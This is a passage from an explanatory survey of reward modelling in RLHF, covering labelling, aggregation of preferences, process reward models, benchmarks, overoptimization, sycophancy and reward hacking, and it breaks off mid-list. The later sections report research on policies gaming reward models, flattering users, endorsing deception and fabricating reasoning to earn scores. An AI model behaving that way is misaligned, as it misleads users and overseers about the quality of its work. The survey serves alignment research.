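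Uncertainty is the most common criterion for choosing which pairs to label, and it comes in two kinds. Suppose a developer trains ten reward models on different samples of the data and uses each to estimate the probability that people will prefer answer A to answer B. If all ten estimates are 50%, the models agree that the answers are about equally good, and another label will be close to a coin toss. If five estimates are 95% and five are 5%, the average is also 50%, but a label would help show which five models are wrong. A rule based on disagreement among the models would pick this second, more useful pair. Another popular rule picks the pair for which the individual models are least certain on average, so it would pick the first. It also gives people the hardest questions.

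Experimental results have not closely matched this reasoning. Both rules often outperform random selection, but random selection has been competitive in some cases, including Christiano and colleagues' 2017 experiments. Kaufmann and colleagues conclude that nobody yet knows which rule to use in which situation.

### Labels from AI systems

Jiang and colleagues write that AI labels are increasingly used, a practice known as reinforcement learning from AI feedback, because human labels are expensive and slow to collect and a fixed dataset goes stale as the model improves. They credit Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, with the first attempt to get preference labels on harmlessness from an AI. In this method, a language model reads a prompt, some human-written principles, and two answers marked A and B. Developers then train the reward model on the probability that the language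 model would reply "A" or "B". Unlike a human click, this probability keeps some information about how strong the preference is.

Other developers use simple rules instead of a judge to label pairs of answers. One rule assumes that a larger model's answers are better than a smaller model's, and another assumes that answers with more upvotes on a question-and-answer site are better. These labels are inexpensive, but they are often wrong for individual pairs and need filtering.

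Jiang and colleagues consider language models an inexpensive source of labels with minor quality issues. They mainly cite Lee and colleagues, who found that AI labels matched or beat human ones for summarization and dialogue, even though the labeling models were more prone to made-up facts and coherence errors. *TaP* reaches a similar conclusion from agreement rates. People and language models agreed close to or above 80% of the time, with a maximum of 90.33%, and language models agreed with each other more than 90% of the time.

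A model can agree with people more than they agree with each other because it can be more consistent than they are, without necessarily having better judgment. In the earlier arithmetic, labelers give the majority's answer 84% of the time, so a model that always gives it will agree with each person 84% of the time, although two people agree only 73% of the time. Because of this consistency, a set of AI labels may contain little trace of the people who disagreed with the majority. The 300 samples in this test are also a small basis for trusting AI labels in general.

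Written principles also leave open whose views count. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, point out that someone has to decide who writes the principles. Anthropic's researchers described their own process for writing them as "fairly ad-hoc".

### What one reward model does with disagreement

People may disagree about an answer because one of them made a mistake, because the question is ambiguous, or because they have different values. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites evidence that majority voting on labels can under-represent some social groups and pass the bias on to models. Standard RLHF pools everyone's labels without an explicit vote and assumes that a single reward function, plus noise, explains them all. Conitzer and colleagues call this an opaque or flawed way of aggregating preferences.

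Suppose 80% of labelers think answer A is better than B by 1 point, and the other 20% think B is better by 5 points. On average, B is better by 0.2 points. But the larger group picks A 73% of the time and the smaller group picks it less than 1% of the time, so A wins about 59% of the comparisons. A reward model fitted to these choices scores A about 0.35 points higher than B. The minority's strong objection has little more effect than a mild one would, because a comparison records only which answer someone chose.

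Training the policy with a weak KL penalty can exaggerate small differences in score. If labelers prefer A to B 59% of the time and the reference model writes both equally often, the best policy writes A 59% of the time with a penalty weight of 1, but 97% of the time with a weight of 0.1.

Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, explain the general result. When labelers differ, a Bradley-Terry reward model does not converge to the average of their utilities even with unlimited data. It converges to the ranking that the Borda rule would give, a voting method that awards points for position. Conitzer and colleagues use an example with 23 voters to show how much the choice of rule matters:

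| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

Under the Borda rule, with 2 points for first place and 1 for second, C gets 25 points, B gets 24 and A gets 20, so C wins. Instant-runoff voting eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and then A beats B by 12 to 11. A third method, ranked pairs, compares the answers two at a time. Majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, so the method drops the narrowest victory, A's over B, and B wins. A reward model trained on every voter's choice between every two answers would rank C highest, and its developers would have chosen the Borda rule without knowing it.

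Conitzer and colleagues want developers to make such choices deliberately, using social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into group decisions. They suggest selecting labelers to represent the people the system will affect, as some citizens' assemblies select members, or letting those people elect representatives. Developers could also let people choose how to give feedback. For a controversial question, a voting rule that picks several winners could select the points to include in a single balanced answer. These are proposals for research rather than tested methods. Kenneth Arrow proved in the 1950s that any way of combining rankings that meets a short list of reasonable conditions makes one voter a dictator, so developers would still have to decide which condition to relax.

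Echenique and colleagues avoid Arrow's result by measuring how strong preferences are as well as their direction. They use a model from psychology in which a person gathers evidence until it reaches a threshold, then decides. People tend to decide faster when their preferences are stronger, so weighting each choice by its response time lets the method estimate average utility even if each anonymous labeler makes only one choice. In their tests, the method approached the true average, while estimates from choices alone stayed biased. But the tests used synthetic data and a dataset of choices between money now and money later, not language-model answers, which people read at different speeds. The method also assumes everyone has the same threshold. Standard preference datasets don't yet record response times, although doing so would cost almost nothing.

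### Pluralistic alignment

Some researchers doubt that a model should aim for a single compromise at all. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, survey 70 works on representing disagreement, and separate three goals that the literature often mixes up. Their example is the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets:

- Overton pluralism means covering the range of views that people actually hold, such as expanding broadly, expanding with exemptions, and keeping the current access.
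- Steerable pluralism means following a stated perspective faithfully, such as giving priority to people with limited mobility.
- Distributional pluralism means giving each view as often as the population holds it. If 50%, 30% and 20% of people hold the three views, so should the model's answers.

Wu and Bodhwani also require each claim to specify whose views the model represents: those of a whole population, a country or region, or a subgroup. A model can predict a population's overall views correctly while being wrong about every subgroup. Suppose two groups of equal size choose option A 80% and 20% of the time, and a model predicts the reverse. Its prediction for the whole population, 50%, is exactly right, but its prediction for each group is off by 60 percentage points.

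Only 29 of the 70 works specified both a goal and a human reference group clearly enough for the main comparison. Some pursued more than one combination of goal and group, so the comparison has 38 entries. Of these, 18 are for distributional pluralism, 16 for steerable pluralism and only four for Overton pluralism. All four Overton entries are about whole populations. Wu and Bodhwani warn that these counts describe the works their search found, not the whole field.

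Standard preference pairs are weak evidence for any of the three goals because they usually don't record who chose what. More detailed data can describe narrower groups, but each estimate is then based on fewer people. A model that changes its answer when told a user's age or religion may therefore be repeating a stereotype, and the only way to find out is to compare its answers with those of real people in that group.

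## Surveys of reward models for whole answers and single steps

The general surveys give the reward model a chapter or two, but between April 2025 and February 2026, six surveys took it as their main subject. Much of the new interest came from reasoning models, which write out many steps before they answer. These long solutions bring back the credit assignment problem, so researchers began to score individual steps as well as the whole answer.

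### Six ways to divide the subject

*A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) covers how preferences are collected and how reward models are designed and used. Developers can use a reward model to select training data, to train a policy on its scores, or to pick the best of several answers after the policy is deployed.

*Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025) uses "reward model" for almost anything that evaluates an output, including a hand-written rule or a compiler. It sorts the literature by the source of the reward, the design of the reward model, the stage at which the reward acts (training, generation or later correction), and the strategy, which may or may not change the policy's weights. This breadth leads Wu to misclassify GRPO as a method without a trained reward model because DeepSeek-R1 combined it with rules. Wu also writes that GRPO avoids both the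 reward model and the value model of PPO, but it removes only the value model. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) lists several systems that run GRPO on scores from a trained reward model.

*Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) includes the older literature on simulated robots and games. It sorts rewards by source (people or AI), by mechanism, and by what the reward model learns from. The mechanisms are rewards for the task itself and intrinsic rewards, such as a bonus for reaching states that the agent predicts badly, which encourages it to explore. A reward model can learn from demonstrations, goals or preferences, and the comparisons that dominate work on language models are a form of preference. When the reward is based on a goal, designers face the reward-shaping problem that Wirth and colleagues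 described, and they often handle it by rewarding the agent for getting closer to the goal.

The other surveys concentrate on reasoning. Liu and colleagues sort reward models by type and then by use, and add some experiments. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) covers only models that score steps. It organizes the work as a loop in which developers generate step labels, build a model from them, and use it to improve a policy that then produces better data. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) first separates trained reward models from hand-written rules and from policies that reward themselves. It then sorts the trained models by architecture (whether they output a number or text), granularity (whether they score answers or steps) and semantics (what a step's score is supposed to mean).

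Liu and colleagues and Pan and colleagues each include a table comparing their survey with others, and each team gives its own survey the top mark in every row. Pan and colleagues say Liu's survey makes only a "brief mention" of reward hacking. The current version of Liu's survey has a section on the subject with five kinds of remedy, so Pan and colleagues may have read an earlier one. Pan and colleagues searched for papers published up to April 2025, and they warn that a significant share of the most recent ones had not passed peer review and that conclusions from them are preliminary.

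### A number, a choice or a written verdict

Most of these surveys recognize the same basic designs, though the names vary:

| Survey | Model that outputs a number | Model that writes a verdict | "Implicit" reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | Discriminative | Generative | Score derived from a policy's own probabilities, as in DPO |
| Wu | Scalar | Generative | Preference data used directly, as in DPO |
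| Liu and colleagues | Discriminative, explicit | Generative | A kind of discriminative model, as in DPO |
| Zheng and colleagues | Discriminative | Generative | Step rewards learned without step labels |
| Pan and colleagues | Discriminative | Generative | A way of spreading reward over tokens, as in DPO |

InstructGPT used a reward model that outputs a number. This kind of model scores each answer once, separately from other answers. Developers can store the scores, sort by them, or feed them to an algorithm such as PPO, which needs a number for every answer. The weakness is calibration, because the scores have to stay on one scale across easy and hard prompts and different styles of answer.

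A pairwise reward model reads two answers together and picks one. InstructGPT's reward model learned from pairs but scores each answer alone, so it is not pairwise in this sense. Reading both answers at once makes small differences easier to notice, but choosing among many candidates takes more work. Scoring 16 answers separately takes 16 evaluations, while comparing every pair takes 120. A knockout tournament takes only 15, but its winner can depend on how the answers are paired. Liu and colleagues add that a pairwise model may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and that language models used this way often favor an answer because of its position. Careful developers therefore also run each comparison in the opposite order.

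A generative reward model writes text before it commits to a judgment. The simplest version is an ordinary language model with a prompt asking it to grade the answer. To get a number from the text, developers often look at how strongly the model leans towards "yes" over "no" when it decides whether the answer is correct:

r = e^(q_yes) / (e^(q_yes) + e^(q_no))

Here q_yes and q_no are the raw scores the model gives to the two words. If they are 2 and 0, the reward is 0.88. Newer versions first write or receive a rubric, a list of criteria, and check the answer against it. DeepSeek-GRM, for example, writes its own principles for each input. A rubric shows the developer which criteria the model used, but if it omits an important requirement, the score can be misleading even when the critique is fluent.

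Liu and colleagues collect nine comparisons between a reward model that outputs a number and one that outputs text (a generative reward model), both built on the same base model. The generative model wins all nine. Most of the tests use best-of-N selection, where the policy writes N answers and the reward model picks one. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the policy's accuracy rose from about 91% to 93.4%, and on harder problems unlike the reward model's training data it rose from about 39% to 44.6%. Liu and colleagues describe the results as independently reported. The results come from two separate teams, but each was introducing its own generative reward model, so neither was neutral. Liu and colleagues also had to read many of the numbers off published charts.

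The extra accuracy takes more computation. In one fairly controlled test, the number-producing model needed 18.7 seconds for a thousand samples and the generative one needed 92.5. In another comparison, the generative model produced about 900 tokens for each judgment and the other produced one. Singhi and colleagues found that having the policy write more candidates can be more efficient than running a generative reward model on fewer. Liu and colleagues suggest a cascade in which a model that needs little computation discards most candidates and a generative one evaluates the rest.

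### Whole answers and single steps

An outcome reward model scores a complete answer, and a process reward model scores each step. The surveys draw the first category differently. Liu and colleagues include any model that scores whole answers, so InstructGPT's reward model qualifies. Zhong and colleagues reserve the term for models that predict whether the final answer is correct. Under their definition an outcome model learns from right-or-wrong labels rather than preference pairs, and its loss is

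loss = −[y log r + (1 − y) log(1 − r)]

where y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and r is the model's predicted probability that the answer is correct. If r is 0.8, the loss is 0.22 when the answer is right and 1.61 when it is wrong. The standard process model uses the same expression for each step and adds up the results.

Suppose a bakery makes 6 trays of 8 rolls, sells 30 of the rolls singly, and packs the rest into bags of 3 that cost 2 dollars each. How much do the bags bring in? A language model answers in four steps:

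1. 6 × 8 = 48 rolls
2. 48 − 30 = 18 rolls left
3. 18 ÷ 3 = 5 bags
4. 5 × 2 = 10 dollars

The third step is wrong because there are 6 bags and they bring in 12 dollars. An outcome model might score the solution 0.35, which suggests there is a mistake but not where it is. A process model might score the steps 0.95, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.9, which suggests the mistake is in the third.

To choose between whole solutions, a developer has to combine the step scores. For the bakery answer, multiplying them gives 0.31, taking the lowest gives 0.4, and using only the last gives 0.9, which hides the error. The choice of rule can reverse a ranking. A twelve-step solution with 0.9 at every step has a product of 0.28, so multiplication ranks it below the bakery answer, while the minimum ranks it far above. According to Liu and colleagues, one team that tested several rules found that the best one may depend on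 the process model.

The fourth step multiplies correctly but starts from a wrong number. A score of 0.9 is fair if it measures whether the step follows from the one before, but the score should be close to zero if it measures the chance that the solution will end in the right answer. Pan and colleagues treat high scores after an early mistake as a defect of models trained to judge each step separately. They also cite evidence that the two measures may be largely unrelated, which is why a reward model called DuaShepherd predicts them with separate outputs.

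Many systems split a solution into steps at fixed markers such as "Step 1". One alternative starts a new step wherever the language model was unsure of its next token, on the theory that it made a decision there.

### Where step labels come from

The most direct method is to have people read every step. For the PRM800K dataset, released in 2023 by Lightman and colleagues, labelers marked the steps of solutions to competition-style problems from the MATH benchmark. The team made each label more informative by choosing solutions that looked convincing but were wrong. Zheng and colleagues regard human labels as the most faithful, but these labels are slow and expensive to collect.

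Math-Shepherd, also from 2023, replaces the labelers with sampling. For the bakery solution, a language model writes several continuations, say eight, from the end of each step, and a program checks how many reach 12 dollars. Six might succeed after step 1, six after step 2, and one after step 3, because it corrects the mistake. The soft label for each step is the share that succeed, here 0.75, 0.75 and 0.125. The hard label is 1 if any continuation succeeds, so it marks all three steps as good, including the wrong one.

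Sampling needs no human judgment of the steps, but it does need a known final answer and a lot of computing, because the eight continuations from each cut must be generated for many thousands of solutions. One project used about 2,457 GPU-hours to generate its data with a tree-search version of this method and about 120 to train the reward model. Athena-PRM labeled its data in 10 hours by comparing a weak model's continuations with a strong one's, while plain sampling would have taken 20 days on the same machines. OmegaPRM reduces the computing by using binary search to find the first error. It tests the middle of the solution, then repeats this on the half that must contain the error, so a 16-step solution needs about four tests.

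Sampled labels also contain errors. They measure how well one model can complete a solution, so if that model cannot solve a hard problem, even a correct first step gets a zero. Pan and colleagues report that labels for early steps are less accurate, and that labels that are too low can make a search abandon a solution that would have worked. A continuation can also reach the right answer through bad reasoning, so the steps before it get credit.

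Zheng and colleagues write that Math-Shepherd checks steps with symbolic tools and consistency rules, but Liu and colleagues and Pan and colleagues both describe it as using the sampling method. A symbolic check tests whether a step is correct, while sampling tests whether it is promising. Other systems do use formal tools. FOVER, for example, labels steps with programs that check logical proofs, which makes the labels accurate but limits them to problems that can be stated formally.

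The cheapest approach is to ask a strong language model to mark the steps. Labeling the data for VersaPRM, a process model for subjects from law to biology, cost less than 100 dollars. The quality of such labels depends on the labeler. Liu and colleagues had ten language models judge whether answers to math and coding problems were correct, and models that solved more problems generally judged better. OpenAI's o3 was right about 96.5% of the answers to MATH problems and 84.5% of those to olympiad problems, compared with 73.5% and 54.7% for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. These models judged whole answers, and finding the exact step where a solution fails is probably harder. Even so, Zhong and colleagues cite a finding that models trained on labels from a language-model judge find errors better than models trained on sampled labels. One team keeps only the labels on which both methods agree.

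### Outcome against process supervision

The standard early evidence for process models comes from two experiments, which Liu and colleagues summarize. In 2022 Uesato and colleagues trained both kinds of model on GSM8K and used each to choose among candidate solutions. Using the process model instead of the outcome model barely changed the rate of wrong final answers, from 14.8% to 14.1%, but lowered the rate of errors in the intermediate steps from 4.4% to 3.5%. A year later Lightman and colleagues had a version of GPT-4 write up to 1,860 solutions to each MATH problem. The process model picked a correct solution 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the outcome model.

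That gap of nearly six points made process models popular, but it doesn't isolate the effect of step labels. The team picked persuasive but wrong solutions for labelers to mark, so part of the advantage may have come from better-chosen examples.

Most later results also show process models ahead, but by smaller margins. In the Math-Shepherd experiments, the process model led by 4.1 points when choosing among solutions from Llama 2 70B, by 2.3 with a specialized math model, and by 1.7 with a 67-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. The lead shrank as the outcome model's accuracy rose, though three cases are too few to establish a pattern. Liu and colleagues also list larger gains, of up to 10 points, from a study by Setlur and colleagues. In that study, however, the outcome model chose among finished solutions while the process model guided a step-by-step search, so the figures combine the effects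 of the reward model and the search.

Separate process models may already be becoming less useful for solutions written by strong reasoning models. Liu and colleagues cite work in which a model such as DeepSeek-R1 rated its own solutions and beat external process models by at least 3.3% on final-answer accuracy.

The case for step scores is weak when they are used to train a policy. DeepSeek's developers concluded that the drawbacks of process models outweighed their benefits in large-scale training, and rewarded outcomes instead. A 2026 study called PAPO tried step scores in mathematical training with GRPO. When they were the only reward, the policy learned to exploit them and training collapsed. Multiplying them by the outcome score brought small and inconsistent gains. The study's proposed method uses step scores only to compare solutions that already have the right answer, so they can't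 lead the policy to prefer a wrong answer.

Jia and colleagues give a theoretical reason why step labels may add little. If the training data cover enough of what the policy might do, learning from outcomes can be as efficient as learning from steps, because the value of each step can be inferred from later outcomes. Liu and colleagues leave open whether process models do badly in training for a reason like this or because nobody has yet used them well.

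### What reward-model benchmarks measure

RewardBench, the first broad benchmark for reward models, consists of prompts on chat, reasoning and safety, each with a better and a worse answer. A reward model passes an item if it scores the better answer higher, so guessing gives 50%. RewardBench 2 tests reward models on new and harder data. Other benchmarks test for particular weaknesses. RM-Bench includes answers that differ by one small error or only in style, and reWordBench rewords its inputs without changing their meaning to see whether the scores change.

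Process models need a different test. In ProcessBench, a model has to find the step that experts marked as the first wrong one in a solution to a math problem. In the bakery example, it would have to name step 3.

All these tests measure whether a reward model can recognize quality in a fixed set of answers, but developers want to know whether the model will help them choose better answers or train a better policy.

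### From benchmark scores to better answers and policies

Suppose one reward model ranks 16 answers perfectly, except that it puts the worst one first. It misorders only the 15 of 120 pairs that involve that answer, for an accuracy of 87.5%, but in best-of-16 selection it picks the worst answer every time. Another model that puts the best answer first and orders the rest at random gets only about 56% of the pairs right, but it always picks the best answer.

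Real reward models show a similar but less extreme mismatch. Zhou and colleagues compared how reward models rank on RewardBench with how they rank in best-of-N selection. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated, ranged from −0.4 to 0.4. It ranged from 0 to 0.7 for RMB, a benchmark that Zhou and colleagues built. A different team found a correlation of about 0.52 for ProcessBench.

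Liu and colleagues tested six process models. They used each one to help two policies solve MATH problems, by choosing among finished solutions and by guiding two kinds of search, for six tasks in all. Models with higher ProcessBench scores tended to do better, but Skywork-PRM-7B, with a middling score, came first in four of the six tasks. With so few models, a rank correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to be unlikely to arise by chance, so the experiment is better at showing that ProcessBench scores can be misleading than at measuring how often they are.

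The link to policy training looks no stronger. Both Liu and colleagues and Pan and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues, which found that reward models of similar accuracy can produce policies of very different quality. Chen and colleagues found that a moderately accurate reward model sometimes trains a better language model than a more accurate one. Accuracy may miss the size of the differences between scores, which Razin and colleagues identify as important. If two reward models both score answer A above answer B, one by 1 point and the other by 0.1, their accuracy on this pair is identical. But with a KL penalty weight of 1, the best policy from the earlier two-answer example writes A 73% of the time under the first and 52% under the second. A smaller penalty weight would make up for scores that are too close together on every prompt, but not for scores that are well spread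 on some prompts and bunched on others.

Benchmarks also use answers from a fixed collection of models, and a policy's answers become less like these as it trains. Levine and colleagues measured a reward model's accuracy at 72.3% on data similar to its training data. Accuracy fell to 65.7% when they replaced some words in the answers with random ones, and to 70.3% when they translated the prompts into other languages. Process reward models trained on math carry over to physics and chemistry but do much worse in history and psychology.

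The direct way to compare reward models is to train a policy with each one, but this is usually too expensive. Frick and colleagues built Preference Proxy Evaluations as a substitute. It combines human preference data with questions whose answers a program can check, and uses measures that the team found to track the results of RLHF training. These measures are closer to what developers need than accuracy on preference pairs alone. Relying on them still means assuming that a good reward model for one policy will be good for another, but in the experiment by Liu and colleagues, the ranking of the six process models changed with the policy they were used with.

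## How surveys treat overoptimization and sycophancy

Early in training against a reward model, a policy's scores and the real quality of its answers usually rise together. Overoptimization occurs when the scores later keep rising while quality falls. Surveys that discuss the problem usually cite an experiment in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022).

### A reward model in place of people

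Measuring overoptimization with human judges would take a huge number of labels, because the effects are small and a curve needs many points. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI avoided this expense by using a reward model in place of people. They treated the scores of InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the truth and used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They trained much smaller "proxy" reward models on 90,000 of those labels, then optimized a policy against each proxy. Because the gold model could score any answer, they could measure how the gold score changed as the proxy's score rose.

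They optimized in two ways, with PPO and with best-of-n selection. To measure how far each method had moved from the starting policy, they used d, the square root of the KL divergence. Best-of-n involves no training, and its divergence depends only on n:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

Picking the best of 1,000 answers gives a KL of 5.9 and a distance of 2.4. The gain in gold score, R, followed a different curve for each method:

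Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constant α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how fast the improvement wears off. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.1, the best-of-n curve looks like this:

| Distance d | KL | Answers per prompt | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | about 6 | 0.9 |
| 2.4 | 5.9 | 1,000 | 1.8 |
| 3.2 | 10 | 60,000 | 2.2 |
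| 5 | 25 | about 200 billion | 2.5 |
| 10 | 100 | about 10⁴⁴ | 0 |

The gain peaks at a distance of 5 (α/2β) and vanishes at 10 (α/β). The last two rows only show the curve's shape, since the largest real run used 60,000 answers. In the experiments, the gold score began to fall within the range the team tested. The team chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it held when they checked it against the 60,000-answer run.

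The reinforcement-learning curve bends more gently. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, it peaks at a distance of 2.7 and returns to zero at 7.4. Gao and colleagues warn that it probably fails close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite. They also found that PPO uses far more KL than best-of-n for the same progress, so the same KL doesn't indicate the same amount of optimization under both methods.

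Part of the shortfall is luck. Suppose the proxy score equals the gold score plus random noise that varies just as much. An answer that scores 2 points above average on the proxy can be expected to score only 1 point above average on the gold score, because half of its lead is noise. This effect shrinks the gains but can't make the gold score fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike the proxy's training data, where patterns the proxy learned, such as longer answers being better, stop holding.

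### Reward-model size, data and policy size

Larger proxy reward models were less prone to overoptimization. The experiments varied their size from 3 million to 3 billion parameters while holding the policy and the data fixed. For reinforcement learning, α could be kept the same across all sizes, and β decreased smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the parameter count.

More data also helped, though less regularly. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training for one pass on four times as much data improved results substantially, while making four passes over the original data gave no improvement over one.

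Policy size mattered less than the team expected. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimization than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started out better. Both reached their best gold score at almost the same KL, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same for both. Two policy sizes are not enough to establish a trend, but the result is relevant to a later survey's claim that hacking gets worse as models improve.

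### The same curve without a reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that DPO is also prone to overoptimization, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two relatives with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC. They tested each method at seven strengths of the KL constraint and used GPT-4 to compare the resulting summaries with those in the dataset.

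Win rates rose and then fell as the KL grew, for all three methods. Under loose constraints, the models did best after seeing a quarter of the data and got worse after that. IPO and the larger models were less prone to the decline. Gao's reinforcement-learning curve fitted the win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL. But a quadratic in d, the square root of the KL, fitted about equally well, so the experiment is stronger evidence for the rise and fall than for Gao's formula. The win rates also rely on GPT-4's judgments, which are only a proxy for quality.

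Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to how little preference pairs constrain the policy. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, and the data contain one label preferring A to B and one preferring B to A. The DPO loss depends only on the probability of A relative to B. A policy that writes A and B half the time each minimizes the loss, but so does one that almost always writes C, which no labeler has seen, as long as A and B remain equally likely. In a small artificial task, all three methods shifted probability onto sequences absent from the data.

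### What ensembles of reward models fix

One remedy is to train several reward models and distrust any score on which they disagree. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues at Google tested this idea in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times on the same preference data. The resulting reward models performed almost identically on held-out pairs. At the largest size, their accuracy on summaries averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models with different pretraining seeds each chose the best of 16 answers, their choices differed more than half the time.

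Each reward model can put its zero anywhere, so to make the scores comparable, the team added a small term to the loss that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero. They then combined the scores of five models by taking the mean, the median, or the mean minus the standard deviation. If four models score a bad answer 0 and the fifth scores it 5, the mean is 1 and the median is 0, which removes most or all of the error. If all five models score it 5, all three methods return 5.

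The experiments produced both situations. In best-of-n selection on summaries, a single reward model's picks beat the fine-tuned model's answers 85.3% of the time. Ensembles of five models that differed only in their fine-tuning seed reached 87.3%, and ensembles of five with different pretraining seeds reached 90%. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same data, so it may have shared some of their errors. When a general-purpose language model judged instead, ensembles still did better, but this judge detected more reward hacking in the policies trained with reinforcement learning.

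Those policies had learned habits that every reward model in the ensemble scored highly. About 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the helpfulness data were lists, but after training against the ensemble, roughly half of the policy's answers were. Summaries copied more text from the source, and a policy trained for factual accuracy began leaving numbers out. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well for close calls but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the members can make the same mistake. An earlier study by Coste and colleagues reached a more favorable conclusion about ensembles, but it relied on synthetic labels.

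### Sycophancy

In Gao's experiments, the labels are correct by definition because they come from the model whose scores are treated as the truth. Human labels can differ from what people would want on reflection, and Gao and colleagues say their setup leaves out this source of error. Sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy) arises from this error.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for sycophancy in 15,000 preference pairs that Anthropic had collected to train helpful assistants. They had a language model mark each answer for features such as truthfulness, friendliness and agreement with the user's beliefs, then fitted a statistical model to see how well each feature predicted the preferred answer. Agreement with the user was among the strongest predictors, but no single feature changed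 an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred.

A weak KL penalty can amplify even a modest preference for agreeable answers, as it does with disagreements among labelers. With a penalty weight of 0.1 and a 56% preference for the agreeable answer, the best policy would choose that answer 92% of the time over an alternative that is equally likely under the reference model.

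Sharma and colleagues also tested the reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 on prompts in which the user states a misconception. The model scored a sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction came with an explanation, the model usually scored the correction higher, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time. Optimizing against this reward model increased some kinds of sycophancy and reduced others, and some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began. Human preferences therefore contribute to sycophancy but do not fully explain it.

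OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later because the model was flattering people, validating their doubts and encouraging impulsive decisions. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), the company wrote that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Standard evaluations and user trials looked good, but none of the pre-release checks tested for sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update even though some expert testers had said that the model's behavior felt slightly off. This is OpenAI's diagnosis of its own mistake, and it published no data to support it.

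A later study suggests why such votes are risky. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did, even when the users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In experiments with 1,604 participants, people rated the sycophantic answers as better and were more willing to use the model again. Training a model on those ratings would reward sycophancy.

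### Tractable and fundamental problems

The best-known survey of what can go wrong is by Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. It sorts problems by the stage of the pipeline where they arise and marks each one tractable or fundamental. A tractable problem is one that better methods could reasonably solve within RLHF. A fundamental one is serious enough that overcoming it would take a method that is no longer RLHF, though developers may still reduce it. The survey lists 23 problems:

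| Stage | Tractable | Fundamental |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | 6, including careless mistakes and labelers who poison the data | 4, including tasks too hard for people to judge |
| Reward model | 1, the expense of evaluating it | 4, including one reward function for a diverse society |
| Policy | 4, including jailbreaks and a loss of variety in the outputs | 2, including pursuit of the wrong goal after training with correct rewards |
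| Joint training of both models | 2, including shifts in the data as the policy changes | none |

The reward model fares worst in Casper and colleagues' survey, which marks four of its five problems, including reward hacking, as fundamental. They argue that no reward model will match human judgment perfectly, and that strongly optimizing an imperfect measure tends to damage what it measures. They cite a proof by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell that reward hacking should happen by default under mild conditions.

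The distinction between tractable and fundamental problems is less clean than the table suggests, and Casper and colleagues call it soft. Their survey also lists overoptimization under joint training, as the problem of deciding how long to train before collecting new labels, and treats it there as tractable. Sycophancy appears as something that worsens labelers' biases (tractable), as something that exploits the fact that people can be misled (fundamental), and as an example of a policy gaining influence over people (also fundamental). It seems only partly fixable, since hiring better labelers can reduce the bias, but they will still sometimes approve of a confident wrong answer. Casper and colleagues write that RLHF can amplify sycophancy, but that how much of it RLHF causes remains unclear.

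### Surveys of reward hacking

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) devote a whole survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, to reward hacking. Their explanation, the Proxy Compression Hypothesis, holds that training reduces the many considerations in human goals to a score or a pass mark, so different behaviors get the same score. For example, a valid proof and a fabricated one that ends in the right answer get the same score from a checker that reads only the answer. Optimization then pushes the policy towards whichever behavior earns the score more easily, and repeatedly training the policy and its evaluator together can entrench the evaluator's failure to tell such behaviors apart.

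From this they derive four levels of hacking:

- At the feature level, the policy exaggerates surface traits that tend to score well, such as politeness or agreement.
- At the representation level, it skips the work and makes up the reasoning.
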